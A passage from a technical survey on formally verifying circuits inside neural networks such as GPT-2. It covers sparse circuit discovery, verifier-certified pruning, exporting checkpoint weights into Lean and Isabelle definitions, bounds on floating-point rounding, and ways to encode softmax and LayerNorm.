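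None of this invalidates a proof that a circuit is correct, because the proof is about the circuit. The bad two-person circuit could be proved correct on mixed-gender prompts, but the proof would not show how the model handles those prompts and would encourage a false guess about the others. A claim about the model also requires the faithfulness theorem, and weight sparsity could help more with that theorem than with the circuit itself. A GPT-2-style model with 8 layers and a width of 2,048, the usual size in these experiments, has about 400 million weights in its attention and MLP matrices. Keeping 1 in 1,000 leaves about 400,000, which is many more than nine but far fewer than a dense model would require.

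### Sparse structure in dense models

Retraining from scratch is too expensive for most existing models. Draye and colleagues start with a finished model and add a gate to each pair of tokens in every attention head. With qᵢ and kⱼ as the query and key vectors, the gate Aᵢⱼ is 1 with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ) and 0 otherwise, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The head's output for token i becomes

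Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · softmaxᵢⱼ · vⱼ

so a closed gate removes the value vⱼ entirely. Further training minimises the expected number of open gates while holding the model's loss near a target. The penalty on open gates grows when the loss is below the target and eases when it is above.

GPT-2 kept 0.22 per cent of its attention connections active, fewer than ten per head in a text of 64 tokens. OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44 per cent. Loss rose slightly, from 3.48 to 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.24 to 2.29 for OLMo-7B. When the sparse GPT-2 continued a repeated string of letters, nine heads accounted for 90 per cent of its preference for the right letter, compared with 61 in the original. Across the other tasks and both models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

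These savings are smaller when measured in arithmetic. A GPT-2 head has 196,608 weights in its four matrices, nearly all nonzero, so reducing 61 heads to nine reduces the number of weights from about 12 million to about 1.8 million. That is a sevenfold improvement, but it still leaves many weights to verify. A closed gate also still requires computing the score qᵢ · kⱼ to establish that it is low. The gates are random during training, so a formal definition needs a fixed rule, such as opening a gate when its probability exceeds one half. The circuit sizes come from rankings made on single sentences with a 90 per cent threshold, so they do not establish a claim about every input in a domain.

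Other researchers made circuits smaller by choosing different units, without changing the weights. Many circuit studies treat the coordinates of an MLP's output as the units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses the hidden neurons between the MLP's two matrices instead, which makes its circuits in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller. The likely reason is that the activation function acts on each neuron separately, but the second matrix spreads one neuron's effect over thousands of output coordinates. A single active neuron can therefore look like a large circuit.

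The task was subject–verb agreement, with pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", which take "are" and "is". The researchers ranked each neuron by multiplying the change in its activation between the two sentences by an estimate of how strongly it affects the answer. They selected neurons on 300 pairs and tested them on 40 others. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect average scores, both when averages replaced everything outside the circuit and when they replaced the circuit itself.

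The number of neurons needed was about as small as the number of features needed with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to represent activations more sparsely. Neurons have an advantage for formalisation because they are already in the checkpoint, while an autoencoder adds a second network to define and a reconstruction error to bound. A 200-neuron circuit still includes more computation than those neurons, because only MLP neurons were candidates for deletion and all the attention layers still run. Each neuron also has 12,288 dense input and output weights, so the 200 neurons have up to 2.5 million.

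### Searching with a verifier

None of these methods guarantees anything about untested inputs. Hadad and colleagues provide such a guarantee by using a network verifier to check each deletion during the search. Their program starts with the full network and works backwards from the last layers. It removes a component only if the verifier confirms that setting it to zero would keep the circuit within tolerance of the full model throughout the input region.

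Verifiers normally take one network, so Hadad and colleagues join the full model and the circuit into a single network with a shared input and have the verifier bound the difference between their outputs. To test all the values the deleted parts could take, they run the full model and the circuit on separate inputs, and the full model supplies the values for the deleted parts.

The table compares this search with the same procedure run on sampled inputs. Sizes and times are averages over at least 100 small batches of images, with one circuit per batch. "Robust" is the share of sampled circuits that the verifier later found to stay within tolerance throughout the region. For the certified circuits, that share is 100 per cent.

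| Task | Components in network | Sampled circuit | Robust | Certified circuit | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

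Certification added only a few components, so most of the sampled circuits were missing very little. Its main drawback is that it takes longer than sampling, which took less than a second. Hadad and colleagues gave the verifier 45 seconds for each query and excluded the 1 to 5 per cent of cases in which the check of the sampled circuit timed out.

The networks are tiny. The digit network has 10,479 parameters, and its certified circuits keep about half its neurons. At roughly 20 seconds per neuron, checking each of GPT-2's 36,864 MLP neurons once would take more than eight days. But GPT-2 is about 12,000 times larger than the digit network, so each query would take much longer and might not finish.

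Certifying a circuit for every value the deleted parts could take is more demanding still. On CIFAR-10, the certified circuits kept 65.6 of the 72 filters on average and took 90 minutes each. Of the circuits found by replacing deleted parts with zeros, 46.4 per cent passed this test, compared with 33.3 per cent of those found using averages. On the taxiing task, 63.3 per cent passed with averages and 57.1 per cent with zeros, so neither choice is reliably safer.

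Adding a component to a faithful circuit can ordinarily break it. In the XOR example, x₂ alone is correct, but x₂ combined with one copy of x₁ is not. The stronger test can prevent this by requiring the circuit to stay faithful for every value its deleted parts can take, over a region that includes all the inputs of interest. Restoring a deleted part then does no harm, because its true value was already allowed. Hadad and colleagues prove this under the further condition that any mixture of reachable activations is itself reachable. When that condition holds, one pass through the components yields a circuit from which no component or group of components can be removed without losing faithfulness.

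There may still be a smaller circuit made of different parts. To look for one, they collect "blocking sets", groups of components whose removal makes the full model unfaithful. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each group, so the smallest selection that does this gives a lower limit on circuit size. In a test on 50 single digits, using groups of up to three neurons, some circuits from the simple search matched the limit, so they were as small as possible.

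### Circuits that survive changes to the dataset

A certificate can also concern the examples used to find the circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses the common problem that swapping a few examples for equivalent ones can change which components a search selects. Its method works with any search procedure. It makes many copies of the dataset, deleting each example from each copy with probability p, and runs the search on every copy. A component enters the circuit if more than a fraction τ of the runs include it and stays out if more than τ exclude it. Otherwise the method abstains, which in practice also leaves the component out.

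The guarantee covers r insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where r is the largest whole number not above

log(1.5 − τ) / log p

An edit can affect a run only if the edited example survives the random deletion. All r edited examples are deleted with probability pʳ, so r edits can change the share of votes for a component by at most 1 − pʳ. A share above τ therefore stays above one half as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least one half, and solving for r gives the formula. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, r is 5. Even unanimous votes would raise r only to 6, so protection against more edits requires deleting more of the data in each run. The true shares must be estimated from a limited number of runs, so the guarantee holds only at a chosen confidence level.

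Anani and colleagues tested the method on image models and GPT-2. A circuit for recognising African crocodiles kept neurons that respond to teeth and dropped one that responds to birds. On images unlike those used in the search, accuracy rose by up to 56 per cent with up to 41 per cent fewer neurons. In GPT-2, the circuits had up to 80 per cent fewer edges and were at least as accurate.

Stable selection is useful, but it doesn't show that a circuit is faithful, since a search that ignored its data and always returned the same ten neurons would be perfectly stable. The certificate also covers changes to the dataset, not to the random starting points that made the two-person circuits above differ. It does not bound what the selected circuit computes on any input, so it can't replace the verifier's guarantee or a proof.

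### Why 511 out of 512 is not enough

Somani's three rounds of trials on a densely trained model of GPT-2's size show how close selection from examples can get to an exact circuit. He tested each round's circuits only once, on fresh prompts, and then added those prompts to the selection set, so he could not keep trying circuits until one passed by chance.

| Prompts used for selection | Fresh prompts | Quote circuit correct on | Bracket circuit correct on |
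|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| 768 | 512 | 511 (17 edges) | 512 (340 edges) |

After the near miss in the second round, Somani changed the selection rule to prefer the largest worst-case margin first and fewer edges second. The resulting bracket circuit got everything right, but it kept all 158 nodes (144 attention heads, 12 MLPs, the embedding and the output), so pruning had removed only connections. The quote circuit was much smaller, with 17 edges, but got one double-quote prompt wrong. Both tasks consist of finding an opening mark and copying its type, so the difference seems to lie in how this model spreads the two behaviours across its parts.

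The theorem requires dec(C, x) = P(x) for every x in D, so it is false if the one missed prompt belongs to D, even though 511 out of 512 is excellent for most engineering purposes. A solver would return that prompt as a counterexample, and no correct proof could exist for a kernel to accept. Nor could someone assume the claim because it is nearly true, since the circuit's answer on the missed prompt contradicts it.

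A perfect score doesn't prove the theorem either, unless the test covers the whole domain. A circuit that is wrong on 1 prompt in 200 would still have about an 8 per cent chance of getting all 512 prompts right in a random sample. In a domain of a million prompts, it would make 5,000 mistakes.

When a circuit fails on only a few inputs, one can settle for a bound on average accuracy or exclude those inputs from the domain. Excluding them is legitimate if it follows a rule stated in advance, such as a limit on length, but removing a prompt because the circuit failed on it only restates the test result. One can also restore components until the errors stop, though the bracket task required restoring all of them. Somani instead replaced part of the model's attention with a short program and obtained the three-edge quote circuit, which is correct on all 1,280 prompts from the third round.

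## Turning stored weights into formal definitions

Pruning produces a list of nodes and edges to keep, but their weights are still stored as raw bytes in the checkpoint. A program, called the exporter here, has to copy those weights into definitions a proof assistant can check. The proof assistant's kernel never reads the checkpoint, so it can't catch a copying mistake.

### Exporting the toy circuit

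Suppose the toy circuit comes from a small model trained in PyTorch, the most widely used software for training networks. The checkpoint lists each tensor (an array of numbers) with its name, its shape, its number format and the bytes of its values:

| Tensor | Shape | Format |
|---|---|---|
| layer1.weight | 4 × 4 | float32 |
| layer1.bias | 4 | float32 |
| out.weight | 2 × 4 | float32 |
| out.bias | 2 | float32 |

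Float32 is the standard 32-bit floating-point format, and the exporter needs to know the byte order to read it. The file stores the weight 3/4 as the bytes 00 00 40 3F, lowest byte first. A program that treated the first byte as the highest would read about 2.3 × 10⁻⁴¹ instead.

Next, the exporter selects the circuit's numbers. Suppose layer1.weight has 0.31 in row 3, column 4, and pruning removed that connection. Pruning programs often record removals in a separate file and leave the checkpoint unchanged, so the exporter has to apply that record and write 0. The output layer has one row for each token, (1/2, −3/4, 0, 0) for the single quote and (−1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) for the double quote. The claim depends only on their difference, (1, −5/4, 0, 0). The exporter should subtract them as exact fractions, because subtracting in float32 can round the result.

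The exporter then puts each matrix's axes in the order the definitions use. PyTorch stores a layer with 2 inputs and 8 outputs as an 8 × 2 matrix, while TensorFlow stores it as 2 × 8. In the toy definitions, W1 i j is the weight from input j to output i, which is PyTorch's order. An exporter for TensorFlow would have to transpose every matrix.

The toy's weights are all multiples of a quarter, so the exporter can multiply them by 4 and write integers. It emits this file:

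```lean
namespace QuoteToy

/-- layer1.weight, order [output, input], in quarters -/
def W1 : Fin 4 → Fin 4 → Int :=
  ![![3, 0, 0, 0],
    ![0, 2, 0, 0],
    ![0, 0, 0, 0],
    ![0, 0, 0, 0]]

/-- layer1.bias, in quarters -/
def b1 : Fin 4 → Int := ![0, 0, 0, 0]

/-- out.weight, single-quote row minus double-quote row, in quarters -/
def w2 : Fin 4 → Int := ![4, -5, 0, 0]

/-- out.bias, single minus double, in sixteenths -/
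def b2 : Int := 0

def relu (x : Int) : Int := max x 0

/-- 16 times the output of the original circuit -/
def out16 (x : Fin 4 → Int) : Int :=
  b2 + ∑ i, w2 i * relu (b1 i + ∑ j, W1 i j * x j)

end QuoteToy
```

The units change from layer to layer. The first layer's results are in quarters, and multiplying them by weights in quarters gives sixteenths, so the final bias has to be in sixteenths too. Scaling is safe here because relu(4x) = 4 · relu(x). The value out16 has the same sign as the original output, so the decision is the same.

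After Lean compiles the file, the last step is to compare outputs. When s is 1, out16 gives 4 · 3 = 12, and 12/16 is 3/4. When d is 1, it gives −5 · 2 = −10, and −10/16 is −5/8. Both match the earlier calculation. The original model has to run with the same parts deleted for this comparison, because otherwise a difference could come from the pruning instead of the export.

### Converting the numbers

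Trained weights are rarely as tidy as 3/4, but they are always exact fractions. A float32 number consists of a sign bit s, eight bits that encode an integer E and 23 bits that encode an integer f. For E between 1 and 254, its value is

(−1)ˢ · (2²³ + f) · 2^(E − 150)

The float32 number closest to 0.1 has E = 123 and f = 5,033,165, so it equals 13421773/2²⁷, which is about 0.0000000015 more than 0.1. If E is 0, the value is (−1)ˢ · f · 2⁻¹⁴⁹. If E is 255, the bits stand for infinity or "not a number", and the exporter should stop. Python's as_integer_ratio function returns the exact fraction, so the bits don't have to be decoded by hand.

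An exporter can write such a number in several ways:

| Representation | The stored 0.1 becomes | The theorem is about |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rational | 13421773/134217728 | The stored weights, with exact arithmetic |
| Integer with a shared scale | 13421773, in units of 1/2²⁷ | The same |
| Rounded value with an error bound | 102/1024, off by at most 1/2048 | A nearby network, plus a limit on the difference |
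| Formal floating point | The bit pattern 3DCCCCCD | The stored weights, with rounding at every step |

Exact rationals are the easiest to read and compare with the checkpoint. They are slower to compute with because proof assistants usually keep them in lowest terms, so every addition involves finding common factors.

A shared scale avoids this, but the smallest weight in a tensor determines the scale. A float32 weight near 10⁻⁸ may need units of 1/2⁵⁰, and in those units a weight of 1 becomes a 16-digit integer. The scales also multiply from layer to layer. After ten matrices with that scale, the results are in units of 1/2⁵⁰⁰, so the integers can have about 150 digits. Proof assistants can handle integers of that size, but computing with many of them takes a lot of time and memory.

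Rounding keeps the integers short. If every weight moves to the nearest multiple of 1/1024, none moves by more than 1/2048. For an output that adds up k weights times inputs no larger than B in absolute value, the total change is at most

k · B / 2048

Zero is already a multiple of 1/1024, so only nonzero weights count towards k. With inputs between −1 and 1, rounding could change the value of a neuron with 768 nonzero weights by up to 0.375, which is enough to alter many decisions. A neuron with only four, the minimum in Gao and colleagues' sparse models, could change by at most 0.002. Weight sparsity therefore greatly reduces the possible rounding error. ReLU never enlarges a difference, and the next layer multiplies the largest difference by at most the sum of the absolute values of a neuron's weights, so one can track the error to the output by hand or with a tactic. If the rounded circuit's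 margin is larger than the final bound, the circuit with the stored weights makes the same decision.

### What exact arithmetic leaves out

A theorem that uses the exact stored weights still assumes exact addition and multiplication, and the running model rounds. Float32 can't represent 16,777,217, for example, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. The sum

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

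is 1 in exact arithmetic, but a float32 program that works from left to right gets 0. Under the toy's rule, 1 means a single quote and 0 means a double quote, so a correct theorem would predict the wrong answer. Subtracting before adding the 1 would give the right one. Graphics chips choose the order of additions for speed, and two machines may choose differently.

Weights and activations are usually much smaller than this, and so are the errors. Small errors still matter when two candidates are nearly tied, and an attacker can search for inputs that cause near-ties. According to George and colleagues, Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 how to exploit numerical error to refute robustness claims about networks.

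For a short list of prompts, the simplest remedy is to run the actual model on all of them, as Somani did in PyTorch alongside his exact verification. This settles the model's decisions on those prompts for the hardware and software used.

For a domain too large to run, someone has to bound the rounding error. A standard result covers the sum of k products. If each operation has a relative error of at most u, and no result is too large or too small for the format, the computed sum differs from the exact one by at most

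ku / (1 − ku) · Σⱼ |wⱼxⱼ|

provided that ku is less than 1. In float32, u is 2⁻²⁴, so a sum of 768 products is off by at most about 0.005 per cent of the total size of its terms. The 16-bit format BF16 has u = 2⁻⁸. With 768 products ku is then 3, and the formula gives no bound at all, though many chips avoid the worst of this by adding BF16 products in float32. With four products, the BF16 bound is about 1.6 per cent. Zero weights don't count here either, because zero times a finite number is exactly zero and adding zero causes no rounding. This holds even if the program stores and multiplies the zeros.

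A robustness theorem can account for rounding errors. In Somani's three-edge quote circuit, every coordinate of the final vector can shift by up to 0.015 without changing a decision on any of the 1,280 prompts. A proof that rounding shifts each coordinate by less than this would extend the exact-arithmetic result to the running model, apart from rounding in the output layer. Somani measured close agreement between the exact computation and the running model but does not claim a proof that they match bit for bit.

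The other approach is to define floating-point arithmetic inside the proof assistant. Rocq's kernel can compute with 64-bit floats directly, which adds the processor's arithmetic to the trusted base. Lean's built-in floats are opaque to its kernel, so Lean can run programs that use them but can't prove anything about the results without extra assumptions. TorchLean, the Lean library that George and colleagues built for defining, running and verifying networks, therefore includes its own definition of 32-bit arithmetic, including signed zeros and infinities. It also has a simpler model that computes each result exactly and then rounds it. They proved that the two models agree on core operations as long as nothing overflows or becomes invalid, but they did not prove that any particular chip follows either model.

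This precision makes computation much slower. One stage of an experiment on a neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds with TorchLean's own 32-bit arithmetic, roughly 80,000 times as long. Proving a rounding bound once is probably more practical than simulating every operation. Newer versions of TorchLean include a tactic that reads an operator's Lean code and proves a bound on its rounding error. George and colleagues also provide a bound for a whole transformer block, which requires the user to supply bounds on the weights and on the exact intermediate values.

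### When the generated file is too large

A definition with 16 entries compiles immediately. Each of GPT-2's 24 MLP matrices is 768 by 3,072, so it has 2,359,296 entries. At 20 characters per entry, one matrix would take about 47 MB of source text, five times its size in the checkpoint. All 24 would take 1.1 GB.

Several parts of a proof assistant can fail on such a file. The parser has to turn every number into a syntax tree node. Elaboration, the step that fills in types and resolves notation, then works out what each number and division sign means. In Lean, even a 3 is shorthand for an expression that contains the number's type and the rule for interpreting numerals in that type. If the finished expression for each entry takes 200 bytes, one matrix takes about 470 MB of memory. Lean also saves the result in a compiled file that every later file has to load.

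Long lists cause another problem because they are nested. A row of 3,072 numbers is stored as the first number attached to a list of the remaining 3,071, and a program that walks through it recursively may run out of stack space. Lean's long-standing defaults stop a command at a recursion depth of 512, or after 200,000 "heartbeats", which measure memory allocation and so don't depend on the computer's speed. Users can raise both limits with a line in the file, but if the recursion limit is very high, Lean crashes on deep recursion instead of reporting an error.

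Rocq and Isabelle have similar problems. Rocq's basic natural numbers are unary, with one nested constructor for each unit, so writing out 13,421,773 would take more than 13 million constructors. Rocq leaves large numerals unexpanded and prints a warning, but its binary integers are a better choice for weights. Isabelle writes numerals in binary, which takes about 24 constructors for the same number. Its build files can set a time limit for each group of theories, so a slow import may stop the whole build.

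Splitting the matrix into one file per block of rows keeps each file within the limits and lets the computer compile several at once. The kernel still receives every entry, so the split changes neither the theorem nor the total amount of work.

A compact encoding reduces the work by packing many weights into a single number. In the toy circuit, adding 8 to each weight makes it a single hexadecimal digit, so a row of four weights becomes one four-digit number:

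```lean
def packedW1 : Array Nat := #[0xb888, 0x8a88, 0x8888, 0x8888]

def unpack (row i : Nat) : Int :=
  ((packedW1[row]! / 16 ^ (3 - i) % 16 : Nat) : Int) - 8
```

The first row, 3, 0, 0, 0, becomes b888, since b is the hexadecimal digit for 11. A full float32 weight takes eight such digits, so the GPT-2 matrix shrinks to about 19 MB, and Lean parses 768 long numbers instead of 2.4 million short ones. However, the definition of the circuit now includes the decoder. A reader has to understand the decoder, or someone has to prove it returns the right weights, and any proof that computes with the weights has to run it. Rocq's built-in 63-bit integers and arrays speed up this kind of computation but enlarge the kernel.

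A metaprogram, which runs while the source file compiles, can read the weight file and build the finished expression directly. This skips the parser and most of the elaboration. As with tactics, a faulty metaprogram can't make a false theorem pass, but it can insert the wrong weights. Because readers can't see the weights in the source, the project has to record which weight file it used, for example by its hash.

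Finally, a compiled Lean program can load the weights when it runs. This handles large models easily, but the loaded numbers never become part of a definition, so no theorem can refer to them. One can still prove a general statement in advance, such as "if the checker accepts a network, the network has the property". Running the checker then shows that it accepted a particular network, but, as George and colleagues note, a Lean proof about that network would also need kernel-checked evidence of the acceptance. In one of their experiments on digit classifiers, a Lean program loaded networks from JSON and recomputed bounds on their outputs with ordinary runtime floats. They call such results "checked" and reserve "proved" for Lean theorems.

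A weight-sparse model makes most of these remedies unnecessary. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, the same matrix has about 2,400 nonzero weights, and a list of them with their positions takes less than 100 kB.

### The Isabelle import

Before TorchLean existed, Brucker and Stell imported networks trained in TensorFlow into Isabelle and demonstrated the approach on a digit classifier (*Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks for Classification in Isabelle/HOL*, 2023). Their *Formalizing Neural Networks* (2026) documents the full library, whose import command is a metaprogram of the kind described above.

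The command reads files exported by TensorFlow.js, the JavaScript version of TensorFlow. In each export, a JSON file describes the layers and a binary file contains the weights. In the smallest example, the JSON file lists a 2 × 1 matrix and one bias, and the binary file stores the three values in 12 bytes. The command inserts the values into the description and turns the result into an Isabelle definition. The user only has to write one line with a name and a file path.

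The larger example, "compass", is a network with nine inputs, a layer of three neurons and a layer of four. It has only 46 weights and biases, but the generated definition fills several pages because it copies everything in the JSON file, including training settings such as the learning rate. An exporter for a circuit should leave out the training settings.

The weights in that definition are decimal fractions. The first is 6684626/10000000, which isn't exactly a float32 number, because its denominator in lowest terms contains factors of 5 and a float's denominator is always a power of two. The nearest float32 number is 11214941/2²⁴, about 0.000000026 away. Another weight appears twice in the definition, as 0.041088365 in the list of weights and as 0.04108836501836777 in the record of how the layer was initialised. Both are rounded forms of 5514787/2²⁷, but Isabelle would treat them as different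 numbers. The differences are far too small to matter for most properties, but a proof about these definitions applies to a network slightly different from the stored one. An importer can avoid this by decoding the bits directly.

Brucker and Stell give the same kind of network three formal representations: a graph of neurons, layers built from lists, and layers built from vectors and matrices. The list version runs faster, and they recommend it for verifying a particular network. The matrix version is better for general mathematics. They prove that the list and matrix versions are equivalent, so a user can calculate with one and reason with the other.

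The importer recognises only input, output and fully connected layers, so it can't read a transformer. Other developers can register new encodings, but someone would have to write one for attention.

### TorchLean's types and import path

TorchLean makes a tensor's shape part of its type. A value of type Tensor Float [4, 2] is a 4 × 2 array of floats, and Lean won't accept it where a function expects a 2 × 4 array. George and colleagues define tensors recursively:

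```lean
inductive Tensor (a : Type) : Shape → Type where
  | scalar : a → Tensor a .scalar
  | dim : ∀ {n s}, (Fin n → Tensor a s) → Tensor a (.dim n s)
```

A tensor is either a single number or a function that takes an index below n and returns a smaller tensor. A 4 × 2 matrix is therefore a function from four row indices to rows, and each row is a function from two column indices to numbers. An index outside the matrix cannot occur in Lean because it would not have the right type.

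Representing tensors as functions makes proofs simpler, since two tensors are equal if all their entries are equal. It also does not specify how the numbers are stored in memory. However, each update wraps another function around the old one, so lookups become slow after many updates. To avoid this, TorchLean can rebuild the tensor as an ordinary array with the same entries.

The type a is a parameter, so the same layer definition works for real numbers in proofs, floats in a running program, and intervals when computing bounds. An author can therefore prove a property over the reals and test the same definition in floating point, without keeping two copies that might become inconsistent.

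LeanDojo's *PyTorch Round-Trip*, part of TorchLean's guide, explains how to bring trained weights into Lean. The user describes a model in Lean, and TorchLean writes a matching PyTorch program. After training, PyTorch saves the weights as JSON, and Lean reads them back. On import, Lean checks the model type, the names and order of the tensors, their shapes, the number of values and the number format. If the expected shape of a matrix is 8 × 2 and the file declares it as 2 × 8, the import fails with an error.

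The checks apply to three example models: a multi-layer perceptron, an image network and a transformer encoder. LeanDojo warns that the round trip can't import arbitrary PyTorch models, doesn't prove that PyTorch's training behaves like Lean's version, and doesn't resolve questions about floating point. A sparse transformer like those of Gao and colleagues would need its own import code to handle its selection of activations and its table of token pairs.

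TorchLean also has a more flexible path. A developer can mark a PyTorch model for import, and TorchLean records the operations the model performs and checks the structure and types of the resulting graph. George and colleagues say that these checks don't prove that the graph matches the Python program. Recording in general may follow only the operations of one run, so if the Python code contains an "if", the recording may keep only the branch that run took.

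### Mistakes that compile

Shape checks catch many mistakes, but not those that leave the shape unchanged. Transposing a 768 × 768 attention matrix gives another 768 × 768 matrix, which would pass every check in the round trip. George and colleagues list several ordinary bugs of this kind in machine-learning code, including wrong masks, changes of number format, and unintended broadcasting, which copies a list of numbers along the wrong axis of a matrix.

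Each of these mistakes needs its own test:

| Mistake | Why it can go unnoticed | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Transposed matrix | A square matrix keeps its shape | Set one input to 1 and the rest to 0; the result, minus the bias, should be that input's column |
| Missing bias | It may be too small to change a decision | Set all inputs to 0; the layer should return its bias |
| Bias added along the wrong axis | The shapes fit if the batch size equals the number of outputs | Use a different batch size |
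| Missing causal mask | The last token may attend to all earlier tokens anyway | Change a later token; results at earlier positions should not change |
| Wrong padding mask | A single prompt needs no padding | Run the prompt alone and in a padded batch |
| Training mode left on | Random deletions can look like rounding error | Run the same input twice |
| Wrong token number | Every row of the output matrix has the same shape | Convert the token numbers back to text |
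| Mixed precision | Rounding can hide a bug or look like one | Repeat the comparison in a more precise format |

An exporter that transposed every matrix and dropped every bias would still be right on all eight of the toy circuit's inputs. Its matrix W1 is nonzero only on the diagonal, so transposing it changes nothing, and the circuit's biases are all zero. The 3 × 3 matrix used earlier to explain sparse storage is a better test because it turns (1, 0, 0) into (0, 0, −2), while its transpose turns the same vector into (0, 0, 5).

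Comparing only the final decisions is also a poor test. A missing bias of 0.1 changes no decision if every margin is larger than 0.1, but it would make a theorem about the robustness radius wrong. An exporter should compare the outputs of each layer, which also catches a missing causal mask. In a circuit with a single attention head, a missing mask may have no effect at the last position because no tokens come after it.

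Rounding complicates all these comparisons because the formal definition and the running model will rarely agree to the last digit. Somani ran into this while preparing his GPT-2-sized model. He trained it until each of its 25 normalisation steps was only a fixed scale and shift, then multiplied those constants into the weights that followed, a step called folding. Folding doesn't change the model mathematically, but when he compared the two versions, their outputs appeared to differ a lot.

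The comparison had run in BF16, which keeps only 8 significant bits, compared with 24 in float32. Folding can change a BF16 result. For example, when the scale and weight are both 129/128 and the input is 3/2, the unfolded version multiplies the input by the scale and rounds to 194/128, then multiplies by the weight and rounds to 196/128. The folded version first multiplies the scale by the weight and rounds to 130/128, then multiplies by the input to get exactly 195/128. The two versions are algebraically the same, but their results differ by 1/128. The gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers also grows with their size, reaching 0.25 for numbers between 32 and 64.

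Somani repeated the folding in 64-bit arithmetic and ran both versions in float32. The largest difference in any logit was then about 0.00007, and the two versions always had the same top prediction. A real mistake, such as a missing constant, would have left a difference that higher precision couldn't remove. He set limits on the differences in advance and exported the exact fractions only after the differences had stayed within them. Loosening the limits until the BF16 comparison passed would have been much worse, because a missing bias of 0.1 could then have passed too. The candidate logits of the final exact circuit matched PyTorch's to within about 0.00000001.

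## Encoding attention and normalisation, with a GPT-2-sized example

An export supplies a circuit's constants, but the formal definition also needs the operations that use them. The toy circuit uses only addition, multiplication by constants and a maximum, so its outputs are exact fractions whenever its inputs are. A standard transformer has four operations that are harder to handle.

### The four hard operations

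The softmax function turns attention scores z₁, …, zₘ into shares:

softmaxᵢ(z) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential of any nonzero fraction is irrational, so no program can write exp(1/2) as a fraction. A proof assistant can therefore compute a sum of fractions exactly, but not a softmax share. It can still define exp by an infinite series and prove inequalities about it.

Layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, rescales a token's vector. GPT-2 does this 25 times, twice in each of its 12 blocks and once before the logits. For a vector x with n coordinates and mean μ, the formula is

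LN(x)ᵢ = γᵢ · (xᵢ − μ)/σ + βᵢ, where σ = √((1/n) Σₕ (xₕ − μ)² + ε)

Training sets γ and β, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Without these three constants, LayerNorm turns (0, 0, 3) into (−1/√2, −1/√2, √2), so whole-number inputs can give irrational outputs. The scale σ also depends on every coordinate. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) points out that this lets each component affect almost every later one. This is awkward for sparse circuits because deleting one edge changes the scale of everything that remains.

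GPT-2's activation function, GELU, multiplies x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal random variable is below x. Φ has no formula in terms of ordinary arithmetic. GPT-2's code approximates it using a hyperbolic tangent, which also contains exponentials, and a formal definition would have to match that approximation.

Finally, attention multiplies pairs of quantities that both depend on the input. Multiplying an unknown by a weight is easy because the weight is a constant, but if a query is 2x and a key is 3y, their product is 6xy, which is not linear. The head then multiplies its shares by the values, which also depend on the input. Each GPT-2 head has 64 coordinates, so for the last token of a 30-token prompt it computes 1,920 such products for the scores and another 1,920 for the average. A sparse circuit that keeps one key channel and one value channel, like Gao and colleagues'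 quote circuit, needs 60 in total.

Solvers handle linear arithmetic reliably. Algorithms also exist for formulas with products of unknowns, but their worst-case running time grows extremely fast with the number of unknowns. No known algorithm can decide every formula that also includes exponentials.

### Bounds, replacements and fixed inputs

One option is to keep the model as it is and prove bounds on each difficult operation. For example, the first four terms of the series for exp(1/2) sum to about 1.6458, and a standard estimate shows that the rest add less than 0.003. That may be accurate enough if the circuit's margin is large.

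*Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) bounds each token's attention share by using the fact that the share is smallest when the token's own score is as low as possible and all the others are as high as possible, and largest in the opposite case. The paper developed this rule for sparsemax, the alternative to softmax defined below, but it works for softmax too. If one of two tokens has a score between 1.9 and 2.1 and the other has a score between 0.4 and 0.6, the first token's softmax share lies between about 0.785 and 0.846. In the paper's tests on a sparsemax network, the range was usually about a tenth as wide as the trivial range from 0 to 1.

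Bounds on products are looser because they are calculated as if the two factors were unrelated. If a query lies between 1 and 2 and a key between −1 and 3, their product lies between −2 and 6. If x lies between −1 and 1, the same calculation bounds x · x between −1 and 1, although a square can't be negative. Queries and keys come from the same residual stream, so the bounds on attention lose precision in this way.

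A developer can also replace the operation with one that is easier to encode, training the model with it from the start or swapping it in afterwards and training a little more. Either way, the theorem is about the changed model, which may predict text less well.

The last option is to fix the input. For a particular prompt, every query and key is a known number, and so is their product. Exponentials and square roots remain a problem because they can be irrational even when their inputs are known rational numbers; for example, exp(1/2) is irrational.

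| Operation | Difficulty | With a fixed prompt | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Exponentials | Still needs bounds | Sparsemax |
| LayerNorm | Square root and division | Usually still needs bounds | A constant scale |
| GELU | Transcendental function | Still needs bounds | LeakyReLU |
| Query–key and share–value products | Unknown times unknown | Ordinary multiplication | Shares chosen by a program |

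Somani made all four replacements and also checked one prompt at a time.

### Sparsemax and LeakyReLU

Sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, introduced, returns the list of shares closest to the scores. More precisely, among all lists of nonnegative numbers that add up to 1, it picks the one with the smallest squared distance from z. They show that the answer always has the form

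sparsemaxᵢ(z) = max(zᵢ − τ, 0)

where τ is a threshold that makes the shares add up to 1. To find τ, sort the scores from largest to smallest and find the largest k for which

1 + k · (k-th score) > sum of the first k scores

Then τ is the sum of the first k scores, minus 1, divided by k.

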